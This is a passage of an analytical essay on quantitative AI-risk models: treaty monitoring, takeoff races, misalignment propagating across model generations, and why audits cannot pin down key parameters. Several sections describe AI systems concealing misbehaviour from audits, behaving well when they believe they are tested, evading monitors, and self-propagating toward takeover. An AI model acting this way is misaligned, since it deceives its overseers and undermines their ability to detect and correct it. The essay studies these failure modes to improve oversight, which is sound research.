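which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m, and no country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556. The warning time w must then be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9.

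If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need only 3.4 months of warning. Cooperation then stays possible until month 31.8. At that point, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up, and the calculation no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need 13.8 months of warning, but they have only 12 even at the start.

This calculation does not use the 75 percent or the 40 percent, and the 18 months hardly affect it. A takeoff of 36 months moves the date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The date depends far more on the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. The payoffs follow from the values placed on survival and strategic control, and Gan writes that no evidence guides those values. Gan describes the date as a boundary for the stated inputs, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last.

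Premise 2 is therefore nearly true of this model. The main exception is the growth of computing power, which can be compared with measurements. Among the inputs that Gan varied one at a time, this growth and the cost of monitoring have the largest effect on when cooperation ends. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But the model's input is the growth of all the computing power that each side has installed, which may occur at a different rate.

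Gan uses the same takeoff model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Agreement among these papers would add little support for any of them, because they share the model's equations.

### What a derivation can add

Defenders of simulation can accept that a model's output follows entirely from its assumptions and still argue that it is informative, just as mathematical theorems follow from axioms but often surprise the people who wrote the axioms. In Gan's model, the visible gap between the two countries stays the same during the pause, while the time to respond to cheating keeps shrinking. A government that watched only the gap would think it was as safe in the second year as in the first. Gan proves that the response time shrinks towards zero whenever the follower can do some research of its own and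 its research capacity grows. The other inputs only affect the timing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has a similar result about competing AI labs. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Because each lab's research would advance every lab together, no lab could get ahead by hurrying, and each would bear all of the danger that its own research added. In Gan's scenario, this pace stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69. The length depends on the scenario, but the pace would match that of a common rule in other scenarios too, provided that publication was complete and immediate. Gan points out that real labs publish late and keep some research private, and that their foreign rivals can read what they publish.

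Some results need no simulation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* describes an agent that controls the switches at a railway junction, where one combination of settings makes two trains crash. Ten switches would have 1,024 combinations. The theorem for finite worlds implies that the agent could rate 1,023 of them as humans do and still be catastrophic, if it gives the worst combination the highest rating and optimises hard enough. This holds provided that humans consider none of the combinations perfect.

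The appeal to surprise succeeds when a person can follow the reasoning without trusting a computer, as they can with all of these results. An unexpected number that nobody can explain may come from a programming error or an arbitrary detail.

A model can also be used to find conflicts between someone's beliefs. Suppose a developer believes that at least 2 percent new misalignment leaks in with every generation, that its teams catch 60 percent of misalignment, and that audits have settled at an observed rate of 1 percent. In the small model, that observed rate implies a misaligned share of 0.01/0.6, or about 1.7 percent, but leakage alone makes the share at least 2 percent. The beliefs conflict whatever the value of g, so the developer has to give up one of them or the equation.

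Gan's calibration has the same kind of conflict. In the model of competing labs, Gan sets the strength of the commercial contest so that labs choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. With the other inputs unchanged, no strength leads labs to choose this split if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. Someone who expects a one-year takeoff therefore cannot accept both Gan's account of why labs race and the rest of the calibration.

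The treaty model also conflicts with the takeoff simulation. It assumes that a country that catches its rival cheating will restart its own programme. Gan set the risk of catastrophe from a race at 40 percent in the treaty game, but in the simulation a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk. At that risk, restarting would recover half of a strategic prize worth 4, with a 20 percent chance of surviving to enjoy it, for an expected gain of 0.4. The extra development cost alone is 0.6, so the country would rather do nothing. Its rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. When Gan uses the simulation's risks in the treaty game, cooperation becomes possible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat of restarting to be credible, and it ends at month 10.4.

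An inconsistency is a problem only for someone who holds the conflicting beliefs and accepts the model's equations. Even that person cannot determine from the model which belief to drop.

A model can also reduce a broad dispute to a narrower one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines two promises that a regulator might make: to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit delay to 12 months. Without any safety research, the final AI system in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous for the cap, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, this takes at least 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 30 (18 for the takeoff plus 12 of delay). Both promises can therefore hold only if safety research is at least 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as assumed. The dispute over whether the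 promises are compatible then narrows to whether safety research would be that productive.

The two sides would still have to find out the value of the disputed quantity. Gan writes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, and the 57 percent threshold itself depends on the scenario. The model helps if both sides accept its structure and can think of a way to study the disputed quantity.

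The dispute may also be about the structure. A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) treated human values as a set of attributes and gave conditions under which every approximation that leaves one out is catastrophic. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* reports an objection by Neth (2026), who found the theorem insightful but too limited in the approximations it considers. An approximation can include every attribute but treat them more crudely. *Fragility of Value* therefore models approximations that depend on every attribute, and finds a condition under which some of these are catastrophic too. Neth could make this objection because the theorem's assumptions were explicit.

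### When rankings survive

The most important defence for policy is that a model can rank the options correctly even if it gets the levels wrong. The small model shows when this works. Suppose a developer can either halve leakage or raise the detection share from 0.6 to 0.8. With the baseline values, halving leakage cuts the settled share from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while better detection cuts it to 0.02/(1 − 0.2 × 1.5), or 2.9 percent. An error in the leakage rate k would change both results but not their order, because both are proportional to k.

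An error in g can reverse the ranking of halving leakage and better detection. The two options are equal at g = 1.67, and at g = 2 halving leakage gives 5 percent while better detection gives 3.3 percent. Anyone who argues that "the levels are uncertain but the ranking is robust" therefore needs to say which input is uncertain. The argument holds if that input affects every option in the same way.

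In Gan's models, cheaper monitoring never shortens the period of cooperation, whatever the payoffs, because it can only increase the amount of monitoring that both countries will accept. But whether a monthly ceiling on risk helps depends on the assumption about the follower. When Gan ignores the follower, the ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk from 75 to 65 percent. When the follower races, the same ceiling raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late, when AI systems are most dangerous, and the follower catches up.

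An assumption about the end of the takeoff matters just as much. Gan normally assumes that the first country to complete the takeoff also ends the danger from the other one. Under that assumption, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 29 percent global risk, compared with 67 percent under a rule that limits capability research to 0.85 percent of computing power and reserves a quarter for safety. If the second country's programme continues and remains dangerous, the risk is 94 percent with the pause and still 67 percent with the rule.

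Assumptions can also change the ranking of causes. In Gan's model, labs race faster than a common rule would allow because they compete for commercial leadership and because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. Which cause matters more depends on the catastrophe risk at full speed, a number that the AI Futures Project made up for an example. Averaged over the two orders of removing the causes, competition explains 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, but 44 percent if it is 25 percent.

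### Predicting the result before the run

A practical test is whether someone could have predicted the result from the inputs alone. With enough mathematics, anyone could derive any output from its inputs, so the test must specify who is predicting and with what resources, such as a competent reader with the equations, an hour and no computer. This reader writes down the direction and rough size of each result before seeing it.

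One of Gan's conclusions would fail this test. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan concludes that in the model the accord does not slow the race. A reader could have predicted this without the calculation, because the model's labs choose only their speed, and the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. The conclusion may well be true of real labs, but the calculation gives no additional reason to believe it.

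The same goes for Gan's finding that the contest accounts for 94 percent of the gap between the labs' incentive to hurry and the industry's. For labs to choose the 50 percent research share that Gan imposes, they must be willing to tolerate an extra hazard of 8.3 percent to arrive a month sooner. Impatience and the shared danger account for 0.75 percentage points of this. Gan assigns the remaining 7.5 or so to the contest, so any motive missing from the equations, such as a founder's ambition, would be counted as part of it. Gan describes the contest's share as "set largely by the calibration target".

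The labs' response to better safety research would be harder to predict. If such research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept spending 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would raise that share to 61 percent, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent. The reader might guess that labs would speed up once racing became safer, but probably not that this would cancel about a quarter of the benefit.

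A result that the reader predicts correctly is still useful for checking the program. If the reader fails to predict it, they have learned something from the run, but the result may not be true. The month 18.9 result is hard to predict because calculating the catch-up times takes a computer, but it is not evidence about how long a real treaty would last.

When a simulation produces an unpredicted result, the next step is to remove its mechanisms one at a time to find the assumption responsible. This is most important for Eicher's combined scenario, because Eicher compared each measure alone and all three together with the baseline, but did not test them in pairs. The benefit may depend on all three, or mutation and improving evaluators may be enough without the changing tests, which did harm by themselves.

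## Parameters that the data cannot identify

Two people who accept the same equations can settle a dispute about a parameter only if different values of it would produce different data. In the small model, they can produce exactly the same data. Call the baseline case World A, with k = 0.02, g = 1.5 and d = 0.6. In World B, misalignment never propagates (g = 0), but more of it leaks in by accident (k = 0.05), and d is again 0.6. The misaligned share settles at the same value in both:

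World A: u = 0.02 / (1 − 0.4 × 1.5) = 0.05

World B: u = 0.05 / (1 − 0.4 × 0) = 0.05

Audits therefore find misalignment in 3 percent of systems in either world, for as long as nothing changes.

Suppose competitive pressure then leads developers in both worlds to cut the detection share to 0.3. The observed rate immediately halves to 1.5 percent, because auditors catch half as much of the same misalignment. In World B, the rate stays at 1.5 percent. In World A, each unit of misalignment now leaves 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 units behind, so misalignment keeps growing until the linear equation no longer applies.

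| Generations after the cut | World A, true share | World A, observed | World B, true share | World B, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 2.2% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 2.9% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 12.1% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 17.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 1.5% |

Two generations after the cut, the share measured by audits in World A is 2.9 percent, almost the same as before, although the true share has nearly doubled. A developer there could easily conclude that the cut had done no harm.

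### Structural and practical non-identifiability

*On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons why data may fail to determine a parameter. A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if changes in other parameters can fully compensate for a change in it, so that everything measurable stays the same. More data of the same kind cannot help, however precise they are. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if it does affect the measurements, but the data are too few or too noisy to show its effect.

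The problem with Worlds A and B is structural. If auditors know that d = 0.6 and see a constant 3 percent, every pair of k and g on the line k = 0.05 × (1 − 0.4g) fits their record perfectly. Worlds A and B are two of these pairs, and k = 0.03 with g = 1 is another.

A record from the years before the share settled would narrow the possible values of the three parameters but not identify them. The observed rate follows the equation next y = dk + (1 − d) g y, so even a complete history can reveal only the two combinations dk and (1 − d)g. For example, if d = 0.3, k = 0.04 and g = 0.86, and the true share starts at zero in both worlds, audits would report the same series as in World A, generation by generation, while the true share settled at 10 percent instead of 5.

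Practical non-identifiability is harder to see from the equations, and modellers look for it with a profile likelihood. They fix one parameter at a series of trial values. For each trial value, they adjust all the other parameters to fit the data as well as possible and record how good the fit is. The data determine the parameter well if the best fit gets clearly worse on both sides of some value.

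Suppose that auditors in World A know for certain that the rate is 3 percent. They then let the detection share fall from 0.6 to 0.55, wait for the rate to settle, and audit 1,000 systems. The expected number of detected cases is about 34 in World A and 27 or 28 in World B. Suppose they find 34. For each trial value of g, they take the matching k from the line above and calculate the misfit, which is the squared difference between the predicted and actual counts divided by the variance expected from chance. The 95 percent confidence interval contains the trial values with a misfit below 3.84.

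At g = 2 the model predicts 55 cases and the misfit is about 8.5, which rules this value out. The misfit falls below the threshold near g = 1.9 and stays below it down to g = 0, where it is only about 1.6. The audit therefore shows that misalignment doesn't propagate very strongly, but not whether it propagates at all. An audit of 10,000 systems with the same rates would raise the misfit at g = 0 to about 15 and narrow the interval for g to roughly 1.1 to 1.7.

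When a parameter is structurally non-identifiable, its profile likelihood is completely flat. This makes profile likelihood useful for large simulations because, as *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012) points out, modellers who can only run a model cannot detect this problem directly.

Parameter values that fit the same data can predict very different responses to an intervention. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* (Kao and Eisenberg, 2018) fitted six parameters to the weekly dengue cases of a 2010 epidemic in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The paper took two sets of values that fitted the cases almost equally well and simulated a common countermeasure, killing 10 percent of mosquito larvae every day. The epidemic hardly shrank with one set but died out early with the other. The two sets had similar basic reproduction numbers, 1.30 and 1.33,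 so the case data determined roughly how fast the disease spread, but not how it would respond to this measure.

Worlds A and B differ in the same way. As long as detection stays at 0.6, anyone can forecast next year's 3 percent without knowing k or g. Outcomes in the two worlds diverge only when someone changes a policy, and people build these models mainly to advise on such changes.

Wieland and colleagues say the remedy is either to measure something new or to make the model smaller. EleutherAI's central calibration makes the model smaller by fixing self-propagation at 1 to solve for leakage. In the dengue model, Kao and Eisenberg had to fix at least four of the six parameters before the data determined the rest.

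A Monte Carlo simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because the data fit every value of g in the sampled range equally well and so can't make some values more likely than others.

### Telling the two worlds apart in advance

Developers could have distinguished World A from World B without weakening their checks, by raising the detection share from 0.6 to 0.8. In both worlds the observed rate would have risen at first from 3 to 4 percent, because auditors would have caught more of the same misalignment. It would have stayed at 4 percent in World B, but in World A it would have fallen to 2.8 percent one generation later and settled at 2.3 percent, because better repair would have left less misalignment for later generations to inherit. Developers could have calculated g from the size of the fall. They would have had to wait a generation or more for the answer, and in practice they would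 also have had to separate the effect from everything else that changed between two generations.

Another way is to trace where each detected case came from. Epidemiologists have to do this for diseases that people catch from animals, because many separate infections from animals can look like spread between people. In a simulation in *Modeling spillover dynamics* (Saldaña, Stollenwerk and colleagues, 2024), a disease that never spread between people, but that animals gave to people a hundred times as often, produced almost the same pattern of cases as one with a reproduction number of about 0.9.

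Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues (2013), in *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses*, found a simple way to estimate transmission without knowing the detection rate. Every chain of infection starts with one person who caught the disease from an animal. If each patient infects R others on average, and R is below 1, the average chain has 1/(1 − R) cases. A fraction 1 − R of all cases therefore came from animals, so R can be estimated as 1 minus the fraction of detected cases that came from animals. This works as long as every case is equally likely to be detected.

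The method gives exact results in the small model. In World A, 0.02 of the 0.05 is new leakage, so 40 percent of detected cases would be new and 60 percent inherited. The reproduction number is therefore 0.6, and dividing it by the undetected fraction, 0.4, gives g = 1.5. In World B, every case would be new.

The estimate is rough when there are few cases. Cauchemez and colleagues applied a version of the method to a new swine flu variant in the United States. Surveillance probably detected only about 0.5 percent of cases. In three of six clusters, the first detected patient had caught it from pigs. This gave a reproduction number of about 0.5, but the 95 percent interval ran from about 0.2 to 0.8 or higher. The dates on which people fell ill can also help. Kucharski, Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing Between Reservoir Exposure and Human-to-Human Transmission for Emerging Pathogens*,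 used them to distinguish infections caught from the reservoir from those caught from other people.

To do the same for AI, investigators would have to find out whether a fault came from a new source, such as a flawed training environment, or from the outputs of an earlier misaligned system. EleutherAI considers it realistic to trace failures to their causes, but thinks this happens late and provides weak evidence on both numbers and causation. The assumption that new and inherited cases are equally likely to be detected is also doubtful. Misalignment that has survived several rounds of testing is probably harder to find than misalignment that has just entered. If inherited cases in World A were half as likely to be detected as new ones, 57 percent of detected cases would be new, and the estimated reproduction number would be 0.43 instead of 0.6, which understates propagation.

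### What the audits leave open in EleutherAI's model

In EleutherAI's model, too, audits measure only the product of the true uncooperative share and the observed fraction. Dividing the observed rate by the observed fraction gives a nominal true share of up to 67 percent today. That figure comes from an extreme combination of assumptions, because it treats scores from audits that deliberately provoke misbehaviour as a rate of 20 percent and assumes that monitors observe only 30 percent of misbehaviour. The low end of the range is 1 percent in the post's text and 0.1 percent in its summary table. Johnston thinks his central value of 5 percent is more likely too high than too low.

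The range remains wide even without the provoked scores. Dividing an observed rate of 1 to 5 percent by an observed fraction of 30 to 90 percent gives a true share of about 1 to 17 percent, so the data don't settle whether development starts below or above Johnston's high-risk line of 10 percent.

Leakage and repair can also mask each other. A steady rate of misbehaviour may mean that little leaks in and developers fix little, or that a lot leaks in and they fix a lot. With the other central values unchanged, halving the fraction of misbehaviour that developers fix, from 28 to 14 percent, lowers the leakage rate implied by the calibration from 0.062 to about 0.05. Raising it to 50 percent lifts the implied rate to about 0.09. (The post's parameter table gives the direction of this effect the other way round, but the calibration formula in the same post leads to these values.)

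Tracking the observed rate of misbehaviour over time only partly helps to distinguish safe worlds from unsafe ones. For every sampled world that stays safe, EleutherAI found an unsafe one whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. A two-point gap is large when the rate is 2.5 percent, and sampling noise alone would not hide it, since an audit of 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about half a point. But measurements from different instruments differ by more than two points. OpenAI's monitors alone gave rates from 1.6 to 4.8 percent for different models.

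The observed rate still helps predict whether a world ends safely. Across all sampled worlds, 35 percent do. If the rate is no higher than today when AI labour equals human labour, the proportion rises to 60 percent, and if the rate is higher, it falls to 29 percent. When AI labour is five times human labour, the corresponding proportions are 79 and 22 percent. But the figures for equal labour imply that the rate is no higher than today in only about a fifth of the sampled worlds, and that it is higher in about two thirds of the safe ones. A government that stopped AI development whenever the rate rose would often stop it in worlds that would have stayed safe, and would fail to stop it in some of the dangerous ones.

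More precise audits of the same sort would still count all misbehaviour, not just the self-propagating kind that Johnston's equations require. In an example from the post, an attacker who corrupts a training dataset can change a small fraction of a later model's answers, but those answers don't corrupt further datasets. An auditor who sees only the answers cannot distinguish this from self-propagating misbehaviour.

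The difference is large enough to reverse the verdict. If one tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the starting share is 0.5 percent and the implied leakage is about 0.0062. Once human labour no longer matters and developers fix 28 percent of uncooperative work, the share settles near

0.72 × 0.0062 / 0.28 = 0.016,

close to the 1.5 percent that EleutherAI reports. At this level there is too little uncooperative work for evasion to have much effect, whereas in the central case evasion raises the share from about 16 to 25 percent. So reducing one unmeasured fraction by a factor of 10 reduces the result by a factor of about 17.

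Johnston recommends a research programme to measure self-propagation, but doubts that one experiment could do it. How well misbehaviour spreads depends on the environment and on the best strategy that any uncooperative system finds, and researchers cannot test every strategy in every environment. RepliBench, a 2025 test from the UK's AI Security Institute, supports the view that current models cannot yet replicate on their own in the wild, but replication is only one of the ways in which misbehaviour could spread. Redwood Research argues that a misaligned system with no good opportunity to spread its goals may not try, so attempts could appear only once systems are capable enough to succeed. In that case, an estimate of g based on past records would be too low for more capable systems.

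### A grid of old and new audits

EleutherAI's main proposal for separating the true share of misbehaviour from the fraction that auditors can observe is to test old models with new audits. Developers would keep old models, the audits of their time and a representative sample of the work the models did. They would then fill in a grid with one row for each model and one column for each audit. A frozen model can't get better at evading audits, so better audits should find more of its misbehaviour until there is little left to find. The level at which the readings stop rising is the true share. Dividing the model's first reading by that level gives the fraction that auditors could observe at the time.

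In the model, an audit finds a fraction m/(m + e) of misbehaviour, where m is the audit's coverage and e is the system's failure surface. The following invented grid applies this formula to three audits with coverage of 1, 3 and 9 and three systems with failure surfaces of 1, 3 and 9.

| | 2026 audit | 2027 audit | 2028 audit | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 model | 2.5% | 3.75% | 4.5% | 5% |
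| 2027 model | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2028 model | 0.8% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8% |

Someone who used only the 2026 audit would conclude that misbehaviour fell by two thirds in two years, when it rose from 5 to 8 percent. This matters for Johnston's fix rate because he interpreted falling scores on a fixed audit as repair, and improving concealment could also lower the scores. The full grid at least reveals the problem, because each later audit detects more misbehaviour in every model.

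Even these nine readings don't determine the true shares. If the 2028 audit already catches all misbehaviour, the true shares are those in the last column, 4.5, 4.5 and 4 percent, and some coverage and failure surfaces would still reproduce all nine readings exactly. Misbehaviour would then be falling slightly, while in the other interpretation it is rising quickly. A better audit in 2029 could decide between the two. With a coverage of 27, it would find 4.8 percent in the 2026 model if misbehaviour is rising, and still 4.5 percent if it is falling. The grid therefore identifies the true shares only when the readings level off with newer audits. EleutherAI reports that re-scoring with newer audits has so far continued to find more misbehaviour.

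Levelling off is the expected result when nothing is left to find, but also when auditors have stopped getting better at looking. Johnston therefore requires that new audits keep finding new faults in new models while the readings level off. He admits that a determined adversary could perhaps meet both conditions by controlling what it reveals, though he thinks this would require a large advantage. The readings might also level off too late to be useful for policy. The conditions of old work are also hard to preserve, because AI agents search the web and nobody can easily save the web as it was.

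A different problem arises if a model behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it. The rate of misbehaviour found by newer audits of the same kind will then level off below the true rate. Suppose that the 2026 model misbehaves in 5 percent of tasks, but a third of this misbehaviour occurs only when the model believes that the situation is real. The audits would level off at 3.3 percent. Auditors would then conclude that their 2026 audit, which found 2.5 percent, had caught 75 percent of all misbehaviour, when it had caught only half. Underestimating the misbehaviour and overestimating the share caught both make the situation look safer. Auditors can avoid this problem by re-reading saved records of real work, but they can recognise only what the records contain.

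A frozen model does not include everything that happened to it in use. Redwood Research argues that an AI system may consider ambitious strategies only when it clearly has real-world resources to use. Auditors who re-test the original model without the shared code and memory files it later worked with will not find goals it picked up from them, however good the audit is.

### How far competition cuts safety effort

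Race pressure is even harder to estimate because it relates the intensity of competition to the effort that developers put into checking and repair, and nobody measures either well. The observed rate of misbehaviour is a poor proxy for that effort. If competition lowers the detection share from 0.6 to 0.5, the observed rate rises from 3 to 4 percent in World A and falls to 2.5 percent in World B. Without knowing g, an auditor can't tell from a rise or fall in the observed rate whether developers are checking more or less.

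Researchers can vary the incentives directly in an experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play competing technology companies in pairs, and analysed 338 participants from 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 units more whatever the rival did. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

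Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would make them lose their whole payoff. The probability of a setback was the player's proportion of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. At 90 percent, always choosing Unsafe was a poor strategy against someone who always chose Safe. The Unsafe player would win but keep only about 12 units on average, while two players who always chose Safe would get about 59 each. Participants in that group still often chose Unsafe.

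The data supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 later decisions. When the race was level, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002).

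The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first-round choice, the p-value was 0.113. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction, so leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

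More importantly for race pressure, every participant had a rival, and the prize for winning was always the same. The researchers acknowledge that they varied only the private risk. Their results therefore provide no evidence of how much more safely people would have behaved with less competition, although the paper recommends reducing competitive pressure. A modeller could reasonably conclude from the experiment that unsafe behaviour may provoke more unsafe behaviour, but cannot use it to estimate r. The stakes also differ from those in AI development, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

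The record of real companies in 2026 is mixed on how competition affects safety decisions. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, which explicitly ties its safety policy to competition. But that summer, while competition remained intense, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training, as Anthropic described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) and OpenAI in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

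These events don't yield a parameter value. The pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so they show how developers responded to visible danger under competition. Nobody knows how long the pauses would have lasted without rivals. Written pledges also don't measure how much checking a company does. A firm could drop its pledge and still test more than before, as we would expect if Rinehart is right that the pressure to release new models encourages better alignment tools.

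To estimate r, an experiment would need a group of players without a rival, or groups with prizes of different sizes for finishing first. For real developers, a modeller would need comparable records of how much each one spends on checking and how long it tests each model before release. Sudden changes in competition that have nothing to do with safety, such as an unexpected release by a rival, would be the most informative. If testing times regularly got shorter after such releases, and shortened most at the companies that had fallen furthest behind, the modeller could use those data to estimate how far r lowers d. The modeller would still need to know g to work out how the reduced detection affects the misaligned share.

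## Which parameters decide the outcome

A modeller can ignore a parameter they cannot measure if every plausible value would lead to the same result. Sensitivity analysis identifies these parameters. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes it as dividing the uncertainty in a model's output among its uncertain inputs, and distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the output is. EleutherAI's 35 percent comes from an uncertainty analysis, so it doesn't show which of the seven sampled inputs puts the other 65 percent of worlds above the 10 percent line.

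### One input at a time

The simplest method is to change each input in turn, keeping the others at their baseline values, and record the result. In the small model, this gives three of the four results below.

| | g = 1.5 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.6 | settles at 5% | settles at 10% |
| d = 0.4 | settles at 20% | runs away |

Lowering detection and raising self-propagation together gives (1 − 0.4) × 2 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the share never settles. Lowering the detection share alone adds 15 percentage points and raising self-propagation alone adds 5, so summing the separate effects would predict 25 percent. Modellers call this an interaction, meaning that the joint effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Changing one parameter at a time cannot detect it, because no run includes both changes.

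Varying one input at a time works less well as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues represent the possible values of three inputs as a cube with the baseline at its centre. Changing one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every run stays inside the sphere that touches the faces, which fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and the runs lie on only a few lines within it.

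Varying one input at a time is enough if the output is a linear function of the inputs, because each input then has the same effect everywhere. The small model is linear in u from one generation to the next, but the share at which it settles is not a linear function of d or g. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third had analysed sensitivity one input at a time, although fewer than a tenth of the models were clearly linear. The method is attractive partly because any change in the output must come from the one input that was varied. Researchers may also prefer it because varying all the inputs at once can produce an embarrassingly wide range of results.

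### Why everything matters near a threshold

The settled share in the small model is k / (1 − p), where p = (1 − d)g. As p approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, so a small change in any input has a large effect on the share.

| Change | Effect at p = 0.6 (share 5%) | Effect at p = 0.9 (share 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage rises by 1 percentage point | +2.5 points | +10 points |
| Detection share falls by 1 percentage point | +0.2 points | +3.5 points |
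| Self-propagation rises by 1 percent | +0.1 points | +2 points |

A statement such as "detection hardly matters" can therefore be true at the baseline and badly wrong elsewhere in the same model.

EleutherAI's central case lies close to a threshold of this kind, which is why a rise of 3 or 4 percent in self-propagation (g) is enough for full takeover. Solving the published equations for the long run gives an uncooperative share of AI work of 25 percent at g = 1 and about 35 percent at g = 1.03. At g = 1.04, the share does not settle below 100 percent. In the central case, if half of all AI work were uncooperative, about 49.2 percent of new work would be too. The share would therefore fall very slowly, and a slight advantage in self-propagation would make it rise instead.

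A threshold also makes fluctuations dangerous. EleutherAI let self-propagation and leakage vary over time instead of holding them constant in each sampled world. With moderate fluctuations, the proportion of worlds that stay below 10 percent fell from 35 to 29 percent, or to 25 percent if extreme values were more common. With large fluctuations, it fell to 27 percent, or to 20 percent if extreme values were more common. According to the post, this happens because a temporary improvement adds little safety, while a temporary deterioration can lead to a permanent loss of control. EleutherAI calls this analysis exploratory because the model was not built to represent the loss of control.

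### Sobol indices

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their whole ranges. The usual measures are Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the output. Let Y be the output and X_j one of the inputs. The first-order index is

S_j = V(E(Y | X_j)) / V(Y),

where E is an average and V a variance. To calculate it, the modeller fixes X_j at one value, averages Y over all values of the other inputs, and repeats this for every value of X_j. The variance of these averages is the numerator. Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017), in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*, explain S_j in plain English as the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one could fix X_j.

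The total index also counts the interactions that involve X_j:

T_j = E(V(Y | X_~j)) / V(Y),

where X_~j stands for all inputs except X_j. Here the modeller fixes everything else, lets X_j vary, and averages the resulting variance over all settings of the other inputs. T_j is therefore the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if X_j were the only unknown. For independent inputs that don't interact, S_j equals T_j and the first-order indices add up to 1.

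As an example, suppose the four cells of the table above are equally likely, and let Y be 1 if the share runs away and 0 if it settles. Y is 1 in one of the four cells, so its mean is 1/4 and its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

The average of Y is 0 when d = 0.6 and 1/2 when d = 0.4. The variance of these two averages is 1/16, so the first-order index of d is S_d = (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3. The same calculation gives S_g = 1/3. The interaction between d and g accounts for the remaining third of the variance of Y.

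To find the total index of d, we average the variance that remains at each value of g. If g is 1.5, the share settles whatever d is, so the variance is 0. If g is 2, d decides the outcome, so the variance is 1/4. The average is 1/8, which gives T_d = (1/8) / (3/16) = 2/3. Varying d and g one at a time from the baseline would have suggested that neither can make the share run away.

In a larger model, a computer estimates T_j from pairs of runs that differ only in a fresh draw of X_j. The numerator of the estimate is half the average squared difference between the two results. With N base runs and n inputs, this takes N(n + 1) runs. For EleutherAI's seven sampled inputs and 900 base runs, that would be 7,200 runs.

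### How the range makes the probability

Suppose the detection share in the small model is known to be 0.4. Misalignment then runs away whenever g is greater than 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the modeller draws g uniformly from 1 to 2, misalignment runs away in a third of the samples. Widening the range to 1 to 3 raises that share to two thirds, without any new evidence of danger.

The shape of the distribution also matters. Replacing a uniform distribution between 1 and 3 with a log-uniform one, which puts more weight on low values, reduces the proportion of runaway worlds from 67 to 54 percent. A modeller could defend any of these three choices, and audits that cannot determine g provide no basis for choosing between them.

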